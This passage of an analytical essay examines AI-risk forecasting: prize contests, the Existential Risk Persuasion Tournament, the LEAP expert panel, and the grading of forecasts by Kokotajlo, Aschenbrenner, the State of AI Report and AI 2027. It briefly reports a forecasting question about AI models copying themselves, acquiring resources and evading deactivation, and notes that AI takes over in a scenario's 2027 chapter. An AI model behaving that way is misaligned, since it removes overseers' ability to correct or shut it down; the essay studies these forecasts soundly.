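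Chow and colleagues also thought that reference classes for transformative AI are hard to construct because it is unprecedented, and they presented this as one reason interest rates are valuable. Two of the winning essays therefore disagreed about which outside evidence to trust. Beckstead was already open to related methods, and had cited an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson, based only on very general priors, that AGI had an 8% chance of arriving by 2036.

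The method used to set a prior for catastrophe can be tested on events that come sooner, although one outcome cannot test the prior itself. Supporters of the method could choose several AI questions that will resolve within two years, such as whether a particular kind of accident will happen, and publish their reference classes and probabilities before the results are known. Critics with detailed models would publish their own probabilities for the same questions, and the logarithmic score would show which approach did better. Good results on ordinary accidents would be only modest evidence that the method works for extinction.

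### The persuaded party as judge

In both contests the funder decided whether it had been persuaded. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit the spending had been a mistake. The Future Fund therefore planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) chosen by the company Good Judgment. They would independently read some of the best-regarded entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused one of its largest prizes, they could recommend an award of $200,000 or more. This check was real but limited, because the minimum award was 13% of the top prize and, as Beckstead conceded, superforecasters have shown their skill only on shorter-term questions. FTX collapsed before anyone could see whether the two panels would disagree.

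Beckstead had the contest judged internally because the fund wanted to improve its own decisions, so its own probabilities were the ones that mattered. This is a good reason for a funder to run such a contest, but outsiders can infer from an award only that the argument impressed the judges.

Open Philanthropy had no outside panel. It kept its judges anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs. This also made it harder for entrants to find any judge's cruxes. Its process was otherwise fairer to unknown authors, because it screened all entries blind and passed every good-faith essay on to the judges. The Future Fund had said it would not read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones.

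The money may not have bought many new arguments. Klee would have written the essay for nothing, or for a far smaller prize, and suggested instead paying 20 postdoctoral researchers for six months to put the assumptions into a reproducible model. Beckstead doubted that this would give the subject a solid basis, but said the fund might pay for a serious proposal. Beckstead also said that if the fund learned little more in three months than it usually did, the prize had not been necessary to motivate people, but the bankruptcy came before the three months were over.

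There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy's contest changed its estimates or its grants. The funder has not published any judge's probabilities from before and after reading the essays, or publicly credited a winning essay with changing a grant. When a reader asked how its views had changed, the organisers replied that the winning entries had not collectively changed the judges' views much. They had been looking for the best challenges to their own position, so the winners were naturally less worried about AI than they were. Even so, they thought the best recent challenge had come from outside the contest, and gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament among forecasters.

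Rewarding clarity is more defensible than it may seem. Nobody could know in 2023 whether AGI would arrive by 2043, so the judges could not award prizes for correct forecasts. Schukraft defended prizes for essays whose conclusions the judges rejected, saying that clear arguments are easier for others to engage with. The essay on interest rates is the best example. It named a measurable quantity and the direction in which it should move, and within three years economists found that it had moved in the opposite direction around AI releases. That finding, which the judges could not have given entrants at the time, is more useful to anyone trying to forecast AGI than knowing who won.

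## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the search for early tests

Open Philanthropy's organisers rated the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament above the winning essays from their own contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people can predict, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier competitions had identified superforecasters, led the research team. Unlike the essay contestants, who had tried to persuade a funder, the tournament's 169 participants held opposing views and tried to persuade one another, while the institute recorded their probabilities.

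### How the tournament worked

Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts, chosen for their publications and work on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

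Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally saw the work of another team. They could revise their forecasts at every stage. Each team wrote up its main arguments. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which was meant to avoid rewarding participants for persuading others to adopt worse forecasts.

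The organisers could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against events. Few people will work hard for a bonus due in 2100, so for later dates the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the basic version in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. An organiser splits excellent forecasters at random into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Suppose the evidence on some risk points to about 2%. If the first team expects the second to study the evidence and arrive near 2%, its best answer is 2%, and the second team can reason in the same way. Both teams learn their scores within days.

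The same logic can support a bad answer. If everybody expects everybody else to guess 50%, guessing 50% earns the best score. Karger and colleagues proposed ground rules to make guessing and collusion unattractive, but no rule removes an error that both teams share. For example, superforecasters who all underrate AI for the same reason will still predict one another very well.

Some evidence supports the method. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring systems. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. The comparison required questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method also works for forecasts about the year 2100.

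### The estimates of AI risk

In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving. A post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar gives these median forecasts for AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
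| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement, because the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour would be only 99.62 to 97, or about 1.03.

The groups' estimates differed most on AI, measured in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general. Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

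Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. The expert figure comes from only five people, so this is weak evidence for the sceptics. Superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two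 groups predicted the experts' views about equally well.

It is also unclear how seriously to take the exact figures. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought that tournament participants would be less affected because they were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be about as large as the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

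### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants were offered money for persuading others, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. The researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those believers also overestimated how worried other people were.

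Participants had more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He would also have preferred to argue about a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level, but the organisers had asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Others recalled waiting more than a week for teammates they knew only by username to reply to written comments. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems suggest that the tournament was a weaker test of persuasion than one might expect from four months of paid argument.

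The release of ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended, and later of GPT-4, did not change many minds either. When the institute went back to some of the forecasters in May 2023, most kept their numbers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that post and later co-wrote AI 2027, did respond to the tournament's results. Alexander lowered an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's.

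### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about AI capabilities. Three concerned AI's scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from those probabilities.

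| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, but this assumes the results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps not much stronger than the single ratio of 3.7.

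The experts also expected fast progress in climate technologies, but it did not come. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and superforecasters thought 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect more from the technologies they study, which would have made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

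Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

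The institute had hoped to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well also share a view of the next eighty. So far, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk have all been close to zero. Skill at short-run questions may have no bearing on long-run ones, but it is at least as likely that the short-run questions were unsuitable. The most and least worried forecasters had largely agreed about dozens of short-run indicators, so the outcomes could hardly favour either side.

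The misses on AI are a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast it will progress, but a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' views on extinction. According to their answers in the later survey, superforecasters would raise their estimate of extinction to about 1% if they became certain of AGI by 2070, still well below the experts' 3%. The remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do, which none of the resolved questions covered.

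The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### A search for better questions

The institute's next project tried to find short-run questions on which the two sides did disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The term covered both extinction and a collapse from which humanity would never recover.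 Members of the two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

To rank such questions, the institute calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. One simple way to write this uses four numbers. P is the person's current probability of catastrophe, c is the probability that the early event will happen, and P₁ and P₀ are what the probability of catastrophe would become if it did or did not. The expected size of the change is

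c × |P₁ − P| + (1 − c) × |P₀ − P|

If the person's beliefs are consistent, P is the weighted average of P₁ and P₀, so the two terms are equal and the total is 2c × |P₁ − P|. A question therefore scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's published code includes an example of a question that scores zero. A forecaster called Eve gives a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Such an attack would not change Eve's 3% forecast, so the question is useless as a test for Eve, however important the attack would be.

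Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The question that would change the worried group's views most was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Whether major powers would declare war on each other and fight for at least a year also ranked high for them, perhaps because such a war would push governments to invest heavily in AI.

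Self-copying AI would also raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. By the formula above, its value to them as a test is 2 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.018 percentage points. If it does not happen by then, their estimate falls from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

This also limits how far the question could bring the two sides together. If such AI appears, the sceptics will still put the risk at about 1%, and the worried group will be more worried. Most of any convergence would have to come from the worried group becoming less worried if 2030 passes without such AI. Karger said that the best short-run question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of 20 or more.

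The question's wording was also a problem. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong could not tell what counted as evading deactivation. It might mean starting a new copy whenever someone switches one off, or breaking into secured private computing clusters and running across them, which is much harder. Two people could give different probabilities only because they read the question differently, and the method would count this as a disagreement about AI.

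The institute had four possible explanations for the original disagreement: people had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things in the short run, they expected different things in the long run, or they had different general views of the world. Karger rejected the first two and saw significant evidence for the others. Participants had each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and understood their opponents' arguments by the end, but they still disagreed about as much as before. The original report used the phrase "potential and pitfalls" to describe adversarial collaboration, while the subtitle of the journal version, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, referred to its "limits".

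The two groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of at least half the population. Karger took this to mean that the groups disagree mainly about timing. The figures do not quite establish that, because the thousand-year question broadened the definition of disaster as well as extending the deadline, and nobody knows how much each change contributed to the sceptics' increase from 0.12% to 30%.

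Searching for cruxes this way takes a lot of work, and AI may reduce it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, notes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so they could in principle go through thousands of candidates. But a crux's value depends on conditional forecasts, and AI systems did significantly worse on those when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is preparing a better measure. The search needs only the simpler kind of conditional forecast, which states what one would believe after learning that an event had happened. Policymakers need the harder kind, which predicts what the event would cause.

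### The expert panel since 2025

In the summer of 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that puts new questions to a much larger group about once a month. The report on LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts (including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The 2022 divide between superforecasters and experts has mostly disappeared on questions about AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the two groups gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts expected more progress. Disagreement among the experts accounts for about half of all the variation in forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The experts also predict much less progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

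Unpaid critics soon found a mistake. One survey question had asked panellists to predict how their fellow panellists would later judge the pace of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers as if they were probabilities. For example, someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% while giving rapid progress no chance. According to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised both the post and the report, and a blogger called titotal then published a full explanation of the error.

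Some of the panel's forecasts already look slow. In August and September 2025 the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the 60% chance were spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance by November 2026 would be only about 7%.

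Something similar happened faster with the time horizon. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By November METR was reporting 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, on a new set of tasks. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of that, it is already about twice the panel's median forecast for December.

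The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest, but they reflect a real change of view because the same people answered both times.

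Assuming that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both groups thought such agreement 80% likely, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Judging by their conditional 75% date of 2065, that overall chance would reach 50% nearer 2057.

The panel's forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Both are below the unconditional 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The 2022 figure is probably higher because of who answered. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose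 movement treats AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity.

Because of this fivefold difference, the pace of progress to 2030 is a far more informative early test for a typical member of this panel than self-copying AI was for the sceptics. Learning the pace would bring two opponents' views closer only if they had expected different speeds, or if fast progress alarmed one of them more than the other.

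The panel has also supplied questions closer to actual harm. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They thought that such an event, if it came, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, this implies about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

Both groups gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic had already released the models, so the order did not meet the resolution criterion.

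## Three published forecasts and the people who graded them

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its questions so that someone could grade them. Other forecasters have published stories and essays about AI, including a story from 2021 and an essay from 2024, and left readers to work out years later which sentences were predictions. A third publication, the annual State of AI Report, publishes a short list of predictions for the coming year and grades them itself. None of the three offered a prize to critics.

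### A story about 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of the near future. For Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), the method was to write a history of 2022, assume that it had happened, write 2023 on that basis, and continue to 2026. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. Anyone who later held this against the author was to produce a rival story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable demand, since a test needs a rival view, but it also protected the story from any critic who had not written one in 2021. (The researcher Jan Kulveit made a bet about it instead.)

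Some lines are easy to grade, such as Kokotajlo's prediction that by 2025 at least one LessWrong post with more than 100 points from readers' votes would turn out to be mostly written by an AI. Others are nearly impossible to grade. "The hype is building", about 2022, gives no measure of hype, and somebody could defend it in almost any year.

Grading a forecast can take judgment even when the forecast gives a number. Kokotajlo put the largest training run of 2024 at "something like 5x10^25 FLOPs", or arithmetic operations, and the words "something like" left the grader to choose the margin of error. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, counted this among the most impressive predictions, but at first cited a model trained with about a fourteenth of that amount. A reader suggested Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer agreed that it was much better evidence.

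Spicer picked 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour grading them, mostly by intuition. The totals below are sums of the yearly figures, because Spicer's own totals contain a mistake.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

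Even the count of 35 predictions depended on Spicer's judgment. When Spicer asked an AI model to find the predictions in the same text, it listed 29. Spicer accepted 23 of them, including two that Spicer had missed. Spicer also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was by then Kokotajlo's colleague, although Lifland did not check or endorse all of them.

Scott Alexander was more generous. "He got it all right", he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024. AI mastered the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda never came. Alexander had reason to be generous, since he co-wrote AI 2027. But his verdict on the general course of events is compatible with Spicer's sentence-by-sentence grading.

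Kokotajlo's own verdict was harsher in places. In an interview with the editor Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo admitted to basically missing on propaganda and overestimating how fast companies would build chip factories. The factory predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge exactly how wrong they were.

It is also unclear whether the successes support Kokotajlo's view of what comes next. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over in the unfinished chapter on 2027, and suspected that many readers who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had found the story reasonable up to 2026. If so, the story's accuracy so far hardly favours Kokotajlo's view over theirs. It is better evidence that Kokotajlo understood how chatbots would develop into agents.

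### An essay with dates

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the computing power used to train leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, while developers were turning chatbots into agents. If this continued, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

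Like Christiano's "reasonable chance", this forecast gives no probability, so if 2027 ends without such models, a grader will not know how much to count that against Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner also predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and "some form of" could cover a great deal. In November 2025 the US government launched its Genesis Mission, using the language of the Manhattan Project, and set national laboratories to work on AI for science. A lenient grader could already count that as a hit.

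In the PDF dated 6 June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that machines would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. On the essay's website, the wording is "many college graduates", which is a much easier standard to meet.

A scorecard from June 2026 covered eight predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay. The grader rated three as on track: AI outpacing graduates, the growth of effective computing power, and investment, which had run ahead of Aschenbrenner's figures. The grader rated as wrong the prediction that open-source AI would fade and secret algorithms would give America a lasting advantage. AGI by 2027 and the government project were still open, and two predictions about superintelligence were too early to grade. The grader also published what would change each verdict. For example, the grader would reopen the open-source prediction if freely available models fell more than 18 months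 behind for two generations in a row. Publishing these conditions is good practice because readers can hold the grader to them.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found a similar split between technology and politics. As of May 2026, most of the technical and industrial predictions it examined had come true or were on course. When the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and experts scored about 80%, Aschenbrenner expected models to master the test "in the next generation or two". By May 2026 a Google model had scored 94.3%. Most of the political predictions had not come true or the opposite had happened, though the deadlines for several have not yet passed. Aschenbrenner expected export controls to tighten, but the Trump administration loosened them and let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China in return for a 25% levy.

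In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude check the essay's main claims and Google's Gemini criticise the results. The June grader also relied heavily on Claude for research and drafting. The two scorecards may therefore share Claude's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two people working separately.

### Ten predictions a year

The State of AI Report (2026) avoids many of these problems. Since 2018, nearly every edition has ended with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months, each meant to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The authors grade them in the next edition, give a reason for each verdict, and never edit the original wording. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

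The deadlines matter a lot, because without them, as in a story or essay, two predictions marked as misses might now pass for foresight. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The authors marked this as a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this as a miss too, although it later came true.

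The authors found that their misses had more to do with timing than with direction. A prediction that came true a month late gets the same grade of "miss" as one that never will. For numerical predictions, graders can measure the speed of progress instead. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) did this and put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The event may have been the wrong size, the trend may have appeared at a different company, or the result may have fallen short of the threshold. A strict resolution criterion counts partials as misses, which gives a hit rate of 48%. The rate is 57% if partials get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. The choice matters most for the 2025 predictions, which had two hits, five partials and three misses, so the same three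 methods give 20%, 45% and 70%. Since the authors themselves decide which failures were near misses, they advise readers to be suspicious of partials.

### Where graders disagree

People who graded the same text sometimes came to opposite conclusions.

| Prediction | One verdict | Another verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No "substantially bigger" models in 2024 (Kokotajlo) | Among the most impressive hits (Spicer) | Wrong, because companies did train some bigger models (Collier) |
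| Hype about chatbots fades in 2024 (Kokotajlo) | Among the worst misses (Spicer) | "Completely on the money" (a reader of Spicer's post) |
| A big company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 (Aschenbrenner) | The clearest miss (Harris) | Not that bad, at less than a factor of two off (a reader of Harris's post) |
| Open-source AI fades (Aschenbrenner) | Clearly wrong (the June scorecard) | A miss, but not a clear one (a reader of the scorecard) |

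The first disagreement is about the word "substantially". Spicer and Collier could agree on the size of every model trained in 2024 and still give different grades if one took the word to mean twice as big and the other ten times as big. When graders accept the same facts but reach different verdicts, the prediction has no resolution criterion, and it is doubtful whether it should count for or against the forecaster.

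Aschenbrenner forecast that "a big tech company", such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would reach AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year in mid-2026. The forecast came from "very naively extrapolating" a doubling every six months from $10 billion in early 2025. In March 2026 Harris put the best available figure at $60 billion and called the forecast Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. When the reader objected that it was not even April yet, Harris conceded that the rating seemed a bit harsh.

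The arithmetic supports the reader, since $10 billion in January 2025, doubling every six months, becomes about $57 billion by the start of April 2026, $80 billion by July and $100 billion only around September. Revenue of $60 billion in March would have been slightly ahead of schedule if it was the right kind. Aschenbrenner was writing about a single large, established company, so neither the industry's total nor the revenue of a young company like Anthropic strictly counts. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* applies the threshold to Google alone, which had not reached it by May.

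Some of the disagreement was about facts. The June scorecard showed revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's path and put Anthropic's at $19 to $20 billion a year. But Metatrends' *Tracking the Singularity* (2026) had already reported an annual rate of $30 billion in April and more than $40 billion in May. Better data can settle such a dispute, but only once the graders agree on whose revenue to count.

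Whether Aschenbrenner was right about open source depends on how his forecast is read. The best models are still proprietary, so on a narrow reading he was right. The June grader chose a broader reading, that secrecy would give America a durable lead, because Aschenbrenner's case for locking down AI companies depends on it. By the grader's estimate, Chinese open models were only three to six months behind, which made the broader claim wrong. The reader who objected thought even this gap was large enough to keep an arms race going. Forecasters have an incentive to prefer the narrow reading and critics the broad one, so a fair grader might report a verdict on each.

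Finding these problems in advance would take less work. A forecaster could show a draft prediction to two people who disagree about AI and ask each what result would make them call it false. If their answers differ, the wording needs work. Having an AI model grade the forecasts afterwards does not solve the problem. The grades from the model Spicer tried differed from Spicer's own by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2, although the model could not search the web.

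### What a hit rate leaves out

Spicer's 54% for Kokotajlo and the State of AI Report's 48% are not directly comparable, because Kokotajlo's list includes "the hype is building", while the report's consists mostly of specific events with a one-year deadline.

Easy predictions inflate a hit rate. Someone who makes ten predictions that everybody considers 90% likely should get about nine right without any insight. Someone else might make ten independent predictions that informed people consider only 10% likely and get four right, a hit rate of 40%. But if those odds were correct, a result at least that good would happen only 1.3% of the time.

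The State of AI Report makes this point itself and describes most of its predictions as unlikely events. But it doesn't give figures for how likely other people thought each one was, and the value of its record depends on those figures. If informed outsiders would have given the 69 predictions an average chance of 30%, they would have expected about 21 hits, and the actual 33 is very impressive. If the average was 50%, they would have expected about 35, and 33 shows no special skill.

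Spicer tried to correct for this by scoring each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on) and multiplying that by a correctness score from 0 to 2. A correct prediction earns 2 points if it was obvious and 10 if it was prescient. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. In an earlier study by the research group Arb, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison is hardly fair.

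Weighting predictions by difficulty is better than counting hits, but Spicer judged difficulty after the outcomes were known. Every prediction Spicer marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Bold predictions may have failed more often, or failed predictions may look bolder in retrospect. The system also rewards wild guesses. A prediction of difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of coming true earns 2.5 points on average, more than an obvious prediction that is certain to come true.

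Difficulty may also explain why all three forecasters seem to do better on technology than on politics and society. With half credit, the State of AI Report's predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, though only four were about geopolitics and the six on policy scored 67%. Spicer had a similar impression of Kokotajlo's story. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* attributes the pattern to technology following regular trends while politics depends on elections and coalitions. That is plausible, but it also means that anyone could have made some of the successful technical predictions by extending a trend line.

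Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A hit rate cannot show this unless they stated probabilities. Suppose the State of AI Report had assigned each of its 69 predictions the same unpublished probability. Its published record would be the same whether that probability was 48% or 80%. At 48%, the predictions would have been perfectly calibrated on average, with a Brier score of 0.25. At 80%, they would have been badly overconfident, with a score of 0.35, which is worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

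*hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how easily a forecast can include probabilities. The forecaster chose five areas, including mathematics and video games, and named two tasks in each. AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If those probabilities were well calibrated, we would expect AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten predictions are too few to prove much, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see all five easier tasks succeed about a third of the time. The State of AI Report has now made 78 predictions, which would be enough for a rough check if each had come with a percentage. Readers can vote on its nine predictions for 2027, and those votes could at least show how surprising each correct prediction was.

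## AI 2027 and its offer of bounties and bets

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025, after more than a year of work. Unlike Kokotajlo's 2021 story, it came with an offer to pay anyone who found an error in it, changed its authors' minds or wrote a good alternative.

Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group, joined Lifland and Kokotajlo around the middle of that year. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. The team wrote one period at a time, each following from the one before, until they reached an ending, then discarded it all and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

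### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its Agent-1 than it would without it. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals the model in February.

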